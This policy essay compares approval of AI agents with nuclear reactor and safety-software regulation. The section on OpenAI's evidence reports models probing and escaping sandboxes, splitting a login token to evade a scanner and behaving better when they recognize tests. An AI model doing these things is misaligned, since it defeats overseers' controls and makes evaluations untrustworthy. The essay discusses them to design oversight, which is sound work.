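In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The share of tests with covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated, and it did so more often after the training. The researchers also found evidence that believing it was in a test caused the model to take fewer covert actions, and they could not rule out that this effect explained part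 of the improvement.

A clean record can be much weaker evidence if the model recognizes tests. Suppose that a model passes 30,000 tests, recognizes 80 percent of them and behaves well in those only because it knows they are tests. Only the other 6,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the same were true of all 30,000 tests, they would provide no upper bound.

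Reactors don't have this problem. Plant staff may prepare for an inspection, but a pump delivers the same flow and a control rod falls at the same speed whether or not an inspector is present.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training say developers should track whether models recognize tests and set blocking thresholds for this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A low measured rate would still be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the tests are realistic or that the model recognizes them without writing it down. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders that score it during training. If the graders could see the reasoning, the model might learn to write whatever scores well, and the developer would lose its main way of finding out whether the model had recognized a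 test.

When an AI does a narrow job, testers can make it hard for the AI to recognize a test. If it handles invoices, for example, they can put forged invoices among the real ones, in the same inbox and with the same connection to the bank. This is much harder to do for the worst dangers of a general-purpose model, because testers can't let it attack a real power grid to see whether it would.

### What OpenAI accepted as evidence

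OpenAI trained a model to work by itself for very long periods and let employees use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behavior that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. In 2026, the company had to decide whether to restore the model's access.

In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep it away from GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while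 its program was running, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

OpenAI paused internal use. It turned such failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Then it put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran.

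OpenAI restored limited access first, which was sensible, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the following weeks. That result is decent evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the failures it knew about, but weak evidence about other failures, because OpenAI had studied these incidents while designing the safeguards. OpenAI would have learned more if it had kept some of the incidents secret from the people who built the monitor.

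The size of the test also matters, and OpenAI did not report it. If the monitor had caught all of 20 serious cases, it could still miss up to 14 percent of such cases by the same 95 percent standard. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier misbehavior, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly. A replay of internal use also could not show what might happen in a cybersecurity evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

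OpenAI later ran the recorded activity from that breach through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in this replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The article also describes a September incident in which a model reached the internet through a configuration error during training. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September incident is only one case, but it is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI built the monitoring without knowing about that incident.

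OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and rewards strengthen whatever scored well. During the hold, OpenAI used smaller runs to study the model's behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend.

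Of OpenAI's decisions, this one is the most like raising a reactor's power in steps, because the evidence comes before the larger risk. The weak point is extrapolating from the smaller runs to the large one, because no theory of how more training changes a model's behavior is as reliable as reactor physics. OpenAI also didn't announce which result would allow the large run to begin. It could learn more from the smaller runs by writing down a prediction before each one, such as how often the model will try to leave its sandbox. If the predictions keep failing, the next run should be only a little larger than the last.

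OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further, arguing that developers should not continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines call for checks on training data and tamper-proof records of what agents did, which would fill part of the gap that Feakins and colleagues found. But they cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that followed all of them would still need a separate safety case for letting the finished model act for customers.

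By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before it moved to outside customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Alignment matters more once the model has wider access. For its powerful Astra model, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before broader internal use.

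A regulator could use the same distinction. During research, the developer would mainly have to prove that the model can't escape. Before release, the developer would have to prove that the model behaves acceptably when it has access to outside systems. Months without an escape are good evidence that the model is contained, but very little evidence that it will behave acceptably with that access.

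### How nuclear regulators judge software

Nuclear regulators face a milder form of the same problem. Some reactors use software to stop the chain reaction or start emergency cooling. Software fails when some situation triggers a mistake that has been in it from the beginning, not because it wears out like a pump, so the usual statistics on failing parts are of little help.

British inspectors use the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which calls for two kinds of evidence, both of which must be sound.

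One is production excellence, which concerns how the supplier made the software. The supplier should follow accepted standards from the first specification to the installed system, run a quality management system, and test every function. People who did not specify or design the software should check it before installation and, after installation, devise the tests that show it working with the plant.

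The other is independent confidence building. A team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with methods the supplier did not use. It assesses the supplier's tests and may also analyze the code without running it. If this team finds many faults, the company must correct them, go back through the production process to find out whether similar mistakes got in elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works.

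ONR also recommends statistical testing. About 46,000 tests without a failure would show, with 99 percent confidence, that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. This figure comes from the clean-record formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.05. But ONR treats such numbers as support and expects the main case to come from examining the design and code.

A demand is an occasion when the safety system has to act. Counting demands is stricter than counting days of operation. If the payments agent has handled 30,000 invoices, but only 12 were forged and it rejected all 12, its clean record covers only 12 demands, and it could still accept up to 22 percent of forged invoices.

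ONR limits how reliable a company may claim a computer-based safety system is. With current techniques, the best claim for a single system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Unless the company can justify more, ONR generally limits the claim to about three failures in ten demands, which gives the system almost no credit. If several less reliable computer systems guard against the same fault, the company should claim no better than about one failure in ten demands for all of them together, because they might fail for the same reason. Where the most important safety functions need several different systems and one of them uses a computer, another should not use a computer.

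### What carries over to a trained model

A developer can meet some of the requirements for production excellence by keeping records, letting outsiders inspect its training data and having people outside the training team run the tests. But while ONR can refer to standards for good practice in writing safety software, there is no comparable standard for training a trustworthy model. Testers also need a complete list of a system's functions to test every one. The payments agent's list is short, since it only has to match invoices, pay the right ones and refuse the rest, but no complete list exists for a general-purpose model.

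ONR's rule about finding many faults has a close counterpart in AI training. Developers use models to generate training data and to grade other models, so a misaligned model can pass its faults on. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should be able to trace everything such a model went on to influence. Without records of that influence, a developer that discovers a misaligned model can delete it and still not know which of its other models are affected.

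Independent checks of the product are harder. An analyst can read a program's code and follow each condition, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that don't correspond to readable rules. Researchers are developing methods to interpret the weights, but as ONR advises for new methods of checking, somebody has to show that a method works before anyone relies on its results.

OpenAI has arranged an assessment that covers both sides. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research will examine inside the company about subversion, meaning models that covertly work against their developers' intentions:

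- training did not give the models an incentive for it;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- their reasoning would reveal it.

The first claim concerns how OpenAI made the models, and the next two concern how they behave. The third depends on the fourth, because a record of no attempts is convincing only if somebody would have noticed an attempt. Apollo Research can examine the incentives in training more directly than a model's motives, so the evidence on the first claim may be the most useful.

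ONR's limits on what a company may claim carry over best to AI, because applying them doesn't require understanding how the model works. Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If three monitors each miss one bad action in ten, and their misses are independent, only one bad action in a thousand gets past all three. But if one developer trained all three on similar data, they may overlook the same trick, and a body that followed ONR would treat the three together as missing one in ten.

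The body could treat the payments agent in the same way. Suppose the company receives 50 forged invoices a year and can't show convincingly that the agent recognizes them. The body could assume that the agent accepts three in ten, or 15 a year. With the bank's limit of €500 per payment, the company would lose at most €7,500 a year, less than the €10,000 in its safety case. The body could approve this step with little evidence about the model, provided that it reviews the approval if the number of forgeries rises. With a limit of €50,000, the company could lose up to €750,000 a year under the same assumption. It would then need either much stronger evidence about the agent or another safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent.

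## What to do when the approved software changes

A reactor license can last for decades, and in that time pumps wear out and suppliers stop making parts. If the NRC had to approve every replacement, companies would put off even useful repairs, but if companies could change whatever they liked, the license would soon no longer match the plant. A body that approves AI systems would face the same tradeoff much more often.

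### Which changes to a reactor need approval

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* reproduces, generally lets the holder of an operating license change the plant or its procedures without asking first. The company needs a license amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the license itself. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

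1. raise the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis report by more than a minimal amount;
2. raise the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction by more than a minimal amount;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover;
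6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The NRC added the word "minimal" in a revision published in the Federal Register (1999). Until then, a company needed approval if a change might raise the probability of an accident at all. That standard was hard to apply, because almost any new part might fail in some way that the old one would not.

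The rule covers operators' actions as well as equipment. If the safety analysis report assumes that operators open a valve within ten minutes, a procedure that allows them twenty minutes also counts as a change.

Suppose a plant replaces a paper chart recorder in the control room with a digital one. The recorder displays a temperature and controls nothing. If it fails, the operators lose the same reading they would have lost if the paper recorder had failed. It can't cause an accident or make one worse, and it doesn't change the plant's limits or calculations. The company writes down this reasoning and installs the recorder. The NRC's guidance on digital equipment (2018) lists this replacement among those that companies can probably make without approval.

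Suppose the plant has two emergency cooling pumps, each with its own controller, and the company wants to run both from a single new controller. The new controller may be more reliable than either old one, but one fault could stop both pumps. The NRC treats any loss of redundancy as more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. The change therefore meets the second criterion, and the company has to apply for an amendment.

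The company's engineers must first establish that a change is safe. The company then uses Section 50.59 to determine whether the NRC must approve it. The NRC describes the section as "a threshold for regulatory review, not a determination of safety." When a company decides that it needs no amendment, it keeps a written evaluation and sends the agency a summary at least every 24 months, so the NRC may first read about a change long after the company has made it.

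### One software fault in several safety systems

Reactors have duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains, so that one can work if another fails. If two trains run the same software, a single mistake in it can stop both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

None of the eight criteria mentions software, so companies needed guidance on how to apply them. The industry published a guide in 1993 and replaced it in 2002. NRC inspectors then found that companies were evaluating digital changes inconsistently and documenting them poorly. The agency issued its clarification in 2018, after substantially rewriting an earlier draft. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, followed with a longer guide, *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020). In May 2024 the NRC again revised the criteria its own staff use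 to judge common-cause failures. Anyone who writes a similar rule for AI should expect explaining how to apply the criteria to be harder than listing them.

Under the industry guide, a company first checks whether a change could harm a function that the safety analysis report describes. If it could, the change is "adverse," and the company has to compare it with the eight criteria. An adverse change doesn't always need NRC approval. These are some of the guide's examples:

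| Change | Adverse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple digital transmitters replace the analog ones that send readings to the emergency systems | No | Engineers can test them thoroughly, similar ones have a long record, and they fail in the same ways as the old ones |
| Two feedwater pumps get separate digital controllers with identical software | Yes | One software fault could now affect both pumps |
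| One device replaces a room's temperature controller and its air-damper controller | No | Losing either of the old devices already meant losing control of the temperature |
| One device controls both the steam bypass and the turbine's inlet valves | Yes | One failure would now disable two functions |

A company can leave the effects of a software failure out of its evaluation if it shows that the failure is much less likely than the failures already in the safety analysis report. It can cite as evidence the design, the way the supplier developed the software, and the software's record in use. That record counts only if the earlier equipment had a substantially similar architecture and worked under similar conditions. The Nuclear Energy Institute rules out this argument when a company replaces the systems that shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling.

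The guide also warns against assuming that a new digital device is equivalent to the one it replaces, because it may respond at a different speed or fail in different ways. This warning applies even more to a new AI model, since nobody can list all the ways it differs from the old one. If a company runs five copies of its payments agent, an update reaches all five at once unless somebody staggers it. The company could update one copy and wait a week before changing the others, so that a new fault affects only a fifth of the payments.

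### How long the evidence stays current

A reactor design stays in use for decades, but the leading AI model is overtaken much sooner. The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

At 1,000 payments a week, the payments agent takes 30 weeks to collect the 30,000 clean decisions needed to rule out a severe error rate above 1 in 10,000. If the company replaces the model after seven weeks, the agent will have collected only 7,000.

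| Time before replacement | Clean decisions | Severe error rate the record rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 7,000 | More than 1 in 2,300 |
| 13 weeks | 13,000 | More than 1 in 4,300 |
| 26 weeks | 26,000 | More than 1 in 8,700 |
| 30 weeks | 30,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A company that always used the leading model would replace it about four times before completing the 30,000 decisions that a step requires. If it had to restart the count each time, it would never qualify for that step.

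Most companies don't have to switch that often. The index covers the whole field, and an accounts department can keep a model that works for as long as the developer offers it. But the developer may retire the old model, and a newer one may be better at spotting forged invoices. A rule that makes switching very hard would keep the worse model in use.

The company can recover much of the lost time by replaying old cases. Suppose the old model has handled 30,000 invoices without a severe error, and suppliers have had time to complain. The company gives the same invoices to the new model without connecting it to the bank. If the two models agree on 29,940, the new model's decisions on those invoices contain no severe errors either, and the clerk has to read only the other 60. This might take a few days instead of 30 weeks.

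A replay gives little evidence, however, about what fraudsters will try next. If the company has shared its invoices with the developer, the new model may also have trained on them. And replay works well only when each decision is independent of the others. When an agent works for hours on one task, its first action that differs from the old record changes what it sees afterward, so the record no longer shows what would have happened.

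### Which changes leave the old evidence standing

Replacing the model is only one way that approved software can change. Depending on the change, the evidence behind the approval may remain almost fully valid or lose most of its value.

| Change | Does the old evidence still apply? | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, meaning a different model | Mostly not | Replay old cases, then let the new model draft payments alongside the old one |
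| Further training of the same model | Partly, because training for one task can change behavior in others | Repeat all the tests, including those on tasks the training did not target |
| Instructions | Usually, for cases that the new wording does not affect | Replay a sample, with extra cases close to the new wording |
| Tools | For the old actions, but not for what the new tool makes possible | List everything the agent could do with the tool and its passwords, and test it |
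| Memory | Less and less as the memory fills up | Give the same cases to the agent and to a copy with the memory it had at approval |
| Number of copies | For a single decision, but not for the total harm or for errors that happen together | Recalculate the worst case and send all the copies the same forged invoice |
| New users | Only if their cases resemble the old ones | Compare the amounts, types and origins of the cases, and check a sample by hand |

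Changes to the agent's memory are the easiest to miss because nobody installs anything. Suppose the agent records that a supplier "always sends new bank details in March." The note may be harmless, or a fraudster may have planted it. The weights and instructions have not changed since the approval, but the agent now treats one kind of forged invoice as normal. The approval should specify what the agent may store and for how long.

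If the payments agent uses a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer may update the model without the accounts department knowing. The company needs a contract that requires the developer either to keep the version fixed or to give notice and wait before changing it.

The clerk's screen can also change while the agent stays the same. If the new screen shows her a green check mark where she used to see the invoice, she will probably catch fewer errors. Under the nuclear guide, a company that replaces a plant's controls or displays has to examine whether operators can still notice a problem and respond in time.

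### What existing AI rules count as a change

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer of the most capable models to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The Act leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. It does not require anyone to approve the modified model.

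OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the California law and with EU rules. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI updates its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks. Examples include further training that changes the model's abilities, riskier uses or connections to other OpenAI systems, and serious incidents.

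OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. At the pace recorded in the Epoch AI index, three or four models could take the lead between two reviews. The exception for an upcoming release saves paperwork, but customers may keep using the old model long after the new one appears.

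When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. An approving body could likewise require the payments company to list, before approval, the changes that would make its evidence out of date, such as a new kind of supplier or a rise in forgeries.

Both sets of rules apply to the developer, so approving handover steps requires a separate rule for changes the model's user makes, such as raising a payment limit.

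### Fresh approval for every change

The simplest rule is that any change suspends the approval until the approving body has reviewed it. Nobody has to argue about which changes matter, and no important change can escape review because it looked small.

If every change needed approval, a company that edits its agent's instructions every week would have to apply 52 times a year. Repairs would have to wait too. If a fraudster finds an invoice that fools the agent, the company might know how to fix the fault but still have to run the faulty version until the approving body replies. Companies would respond by batching their changes, which would make each review harder.

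The delay does less harm if the company may always reduce the agent's authority without asking. It could lower the payment limit, return to an earlier approved version, or let the agent only draft payments until the repair is approved. The clerk then has more work during the wait, but the company isn't left exposed to fraud. Even so, the rule probably makes sense only where a single severe error would do irreparable harm, or where the system seldom changes.

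### Approval only for changes that meet criteria

A version of section 50.59 for AI could require approval when a change:

- raises the frequency or cost of severe errors by more than an agreed amount;
- gives the agent a way to cause harm that the safety case does not cover;
- allows one fault to affect more copies, or removes a separate check;
- loosens a limit in the operating envelope;
- alters a test or monitor on which the safety case depends.

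The company could correct a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions without approval, but it would need approval to let the agent read new bank details from emails, because that creates a new way to lose money.

The main objection is that the company judges its own changes, and it wants to avoid the delay of a review. For example, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant in California, starting in 2009 and 2010. These are large heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor turns other water into steam. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the company relied on section 50.59 and did not get the NRC's review and approval first. In 2012 one of the new generators leaked slightly, and inspections found premature wear in both reactors. The NRC later blamed vibration caused by changes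 in the design.

The plant closed permanently in 2013. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined how the agency had supervised the company's use of the rule. The report found that stricter oversight might have prevented the problem, according to Utility Dive. A former NRC official told the investigators that the company should have applied for an amendment, and that a review might have revealed the flaw. Nobody can know whether it would have, but no outside reviewer had to approve the new design before installation, because the company had classified the change as one that needed no approval.

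The NRC's *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015) describes a response that included clearer guidance and more training for its staff. In July 2026 the agency proposed giving companies more freedom, as part of a package that its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC announcement). ANS's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* explains that companies could use calculated risks to show that a change increases risk only minimally. They could also change some calculation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable program for checking them. This freedom is easier to defend for reactors than for AI, because no comparable calculation exists for how an update changes a model's behavior.

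Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 updates raises the rate of severe errors by 5 percent, the rate ends up about 2.7 times as high, yet no practical test would detect any single increase. Under section 50.59, companies compare each change with the safety analysis report as updated for earlier changes, including those they made without approval. For AI, the body should instead require companies to compare each update with the version it last approved.

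To limit the company's power to judge its own changes, the body could require it to file its written evaluation before a change takes effect and allow a few days for objections. The body could also examine a random sample of these evaluations in detail. And it could treat every new set of weights as a change that needs approval, so that the company no longer makes the hardest judgment itself.

### Changes approved in advance

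When the body approves the system, it can also approve a plan for future changes. American law has let the Food and Drug Administration do this for medical devices since 2022, so a manufacturer can update a device without a new application as long as it follows the approved plan.

For the payments agent, the plan might allow the company to install a newer model from the same developer if:

- the model makes no severe error when it replays last year's invoices;
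- it rejects 300 forged invoices that the body has kept secret;
- one copy runs for a week with a limit of €50 per payment before the others change;
- the company can restore the old model within an hour.

If the model rejects all 300 forgeries, the body can conclude that it accepts at most about 1 in 100 of that kind. The company could complete the plan in two weeks, fast enough to keep up with new models. The plan would not cover new tools or a higher limit, and it would end after a year or after the first severe error.

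The plan's weakness is that people write it with today's models in mind. A later model may handle invoices perfectly but also be far better at breaking into computers, and none of these four tests would reveal that ability. The plan should therefore include a condition about the model as a whole, such as requiring the company to apply for a full review if the developer's own safety report puts the new model in a higher risk category.

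The secret test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because the developer might learn something about the forgeries each time a model takes it, especially if they pass through the developer's computers. The body would have to replace some of the forgeries after every use, and somebody would have to pay for that.

### Permission that lapses without current evidence

The other three rules take effect when somebody changes the system, but evidence can also become outdated while the system stays the same. For example, if a new gang starts forging invoices from the company's suppliers, last year's record no longer shows how well the agent will do.

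Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes software that adjusts an agent's authority as the evidence changes. Each piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it passes two checks:

*Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)*

Here *Xₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result may be valid, because the test was sound and the result has not expired, but not applicable, because the market is now much more turbulent than it was during the test.

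Evidence that passes both checks supports claims about the agent, such as the claim that it can trade safely without supervision. A human-written policy turns those claims into limits on what the agent may do. These limits can tighten and later loosen, but never beyond a ceiling that people set separately.

The software also numbers each version of the agent's authority. Suppose the software approves an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, the agent's limit is lowered because of new evidence, which creates version 42. The software then refuses the order, which needs a new approval.

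Shajari tested a prototype in six cases with a trading agent and a simulated broker:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries a kind of trade that nobody has authorized | The software refuses it |
| A different model replaces the tested one | The agent's authority shrinks |
| The market leaves the conditions of the tests, then returns to them | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent loses live trading, then regains its authority |
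| Two policies receive the same evidence | One ends live trading and allows $1,000 per order, while the other keeps live trading and allows $5,000 |
| Somebody changes the color theme of a dashboard | Nothing happens |
| An order carries an approval from before a reduction in authority | The software refuses it before it reaches the broker |

These results show that the prototype worked as Shajari designed it, but not that agents cause less harm under it. He did not test agents that learn while in use, fields other than trading, or a real broker. He also did not test raising an agent's authority above its starting level, which is what a handover step does. So the approach may be useful for reducing an agent's authority under a ceiling that an outside body has approved, but the results provide no evidence that software should raise that ceiling.

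It also depends on a list of which evidence relies on which conditions. The prototype ignored the new color theme because nobody had listed it as relevant, and it would also ignore a dangerous change that nobody had listed. Shajari acknowledges that the tests don't show that the list is complete. An expiry date would limit how long an overlooked change could go unexamined. For example, all evidence could lapse after 90 days unless the company renewed it with a fresh sample of checked payments.

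Another objection is that the authority may lapse when the company most needs the agent, such as at the end of the financial year, when many invoices look unusual. If the agent suddenly stops paying, the clerks will have more invoices than they can process, and somebody will ask for a more generous policy. That would matter a lot, because in the case with two policies, the same evidence led to very different limits. The outside body should therefore approve the policy as well as the ceiling. It could also reduce the agent's limit gradually, first from €500 to €100, so that the clerks take over only the larger payments.

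The body can use different rules for different changes to the same agent. The payments company could edit instructions under the criteria, replace the model under a plan approved in advance, and apply again for new tools or higher limits. Its evidence would still expire after 90 days, even if nothing had changed. If the company and the body disagree about which rule applies to a change, the stricter one should apply until they settle it. In the meantime, the company should either keep running the old version or limit the agent to drafting payments.

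## Who should decide, and with what powers

An approval procedure needs a decision-maker whose refusal is binding. The NRC's refusal is binding because the Atomic Energy Act makes it illegal to run a reactor without a license. The agency can set conditions without a company's consent, and it can fine a company that breaks them or suspend its license. It has to give reasons for its decisions, and a court can overturn a decision that the record does not support. It also employs its own inspectors, some of whom work full-time at the plants, so it doesn't depend solely on the company for information.

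The Act gives a hearing to anyone "whose interest may be affected" by a licensing decision. For a new reactor, the NRC usually presumes that people living within about 50 miles have such an interest. No similar distance can show who an AI system might affect. A company's suppliers could reasonably ask for a hearing about its payments agent, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's evaluation and couldn't have known that the agents might attack it. For the most capable models, an approving body could appoint a public advocate, who would see the confidential evidence and object on behalf of people who don't know they are at risk.

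These powers are strong because a company cannot proceed without the NRC's approval. If it could start its reactor while the NRC was still reviewing the application, the inspections and the hearing would produce little more than advice.

### When the same agency promotes and regulates

The Atomic Energy Commission had similar licensing powers, but it also promoted nuclear power. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) trace the commission to a 1946 law that gave priority to weapons. In 1954 Congress revised the law to bring in private companies. The commission then paid for reactor research, encouraged companies to build reactors, and judged whether those reactors were safe.

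The reactor near Detroit shows what this conflict of interest could lead to. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld their report and issued the construction permit two months later. Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisers a permanent statutory committee and requiring the commission to publish their reports on reactor applications, which made the conflict harder to hide but did not remove it.

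Congress removed the conflict in 1974 by splitting the commission. Reactor research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing went to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975. Most of the regulatory staff moved to the NRC, so the split mainly changed whom they worked for.

Japan kept the two jobs together for much longer. Its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the Fukushima accident of March 2011 resulted from collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity.

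In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. An official who hopes to return to such a ministry has a reason not to annoy it, even if the regulator is formally separate.

In November 2024 the new authority rejected the restart of Tsuruga 2, which first operated in 1987, because the owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Justice Douglas had doubted that an agency would refuse a finished plant once the money was spent. This single case doesn't prove that the reform caused the refusal, because the accident had also changed public opinion and the safety rules.

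The same problem could easily arise with AI. Under a draft bill by Anthropic, only the US Department of Commerce, whose main job is to promote American business, could ask a court to halt a model. California collects a lot of tax revenue from the AI industry. These interests don't disqualify either government from regulating AI, but the officials who decide on AI systems should have a separate budget and a superior who isn't responsible for the industry's growth.

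### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

Even a formally independent regulator can lose some of its independence. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, and cut its advisory committee on reactor safeguards to the minimum the law requires.

The NRC also has to reconsider two foundations of radiation safety. One is the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose of radiation, however small, raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. The other is the principle that companies should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when it is already below the legal limit.

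The government argues that the NRC has guarded against remote dangers while ignoring the drawbacks of having fewer reactors. According to the order, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC authorized after that had entered commercial operation by the time of the order. The government adds that pollution from other energy sources also harms people. This is a fair point about incentives, because people will blame the NRC for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for deaths from a coal plant that kept running because a reactor was never built.

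The reactor count is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Zimmer failed over construction quality and Shoreham over evacuation planning. At Vogtle, the cost overruns came after the license. Companies also build fewer plants when demand for electricity grows slowly or other fuels are cheap.

Guerra and Khlaaf object that the government is relaxing long-established standards without well-researched replacements. They connect this with the AI industry's demand for electricity, since a large reactor takes ten to twenty years to develop and AI companies want power much sooner. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that are to supply them. Khlaaf, who proposed nuclear regulation as a model for AI in 2023, now thinks that pressure from AI companies is weakening nuclear regulation itself.

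An 18-month deadline doesn't by itself prevent a careful review. The NRC's staff finished its Kemmerer review in less time, although that review was only for a construction permit. The order enforces its deadlines by capping the fees the agency can collect. A missed deadline does not count as an approval. Anyone who copies the deadlines for AI should keep that rule, because otherwise a developer could win approval by submitting more material than the reviewers could read in time.

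Dismissals are a greater threat to independence. In June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without giving a cause, although the statute lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

In 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let the president keep dismissed officials out of office while they sued. It did so in May for members of two boards that deal with labor disputes and federal employment, in July for three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and in September for Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission. In Slaughter's case it also agreed to reconsider the 1935 precedent, and it heard arguments that December.

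Whatever protection the final ruling in that case leaves, the interim orders show that a removed commissioner who sues may spend most of the remaining term out of office, and the other commissioners will know this. The design of a new body should therefore not rely on job security alone. Political pressure is at least easier to see if the law lists the findings an approval requires and the staff publish their assessment before the commissioners vote. The president could not remove the members of a state body, though a governor could put pressure on them instead.

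### What California has passed and what it has proposed

California has done more than any other American state to create bodies that check AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's reproduction of the bill (*SB 813*, 2026). The law creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI developers and their models. The state will require them to have suitable expertise, credible methods, and independence from the companies they assess.

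Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1. He also calls it the first law of its kind in the nation, which is doubtful because Virginia enacted a law in April 2026 that lets verification organizations apply for a state license (LegiList, *HB 797*, 2026).

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out both laws faster. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom's order also revived the idea of a "kill switch" for AI systems, which was part of a bill he vetoed in 2024.

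The order led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on November 18. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. According to the governor's announcement, which Random Length News printed, companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set the standards, and licensed verification organizations would turn them into tests.

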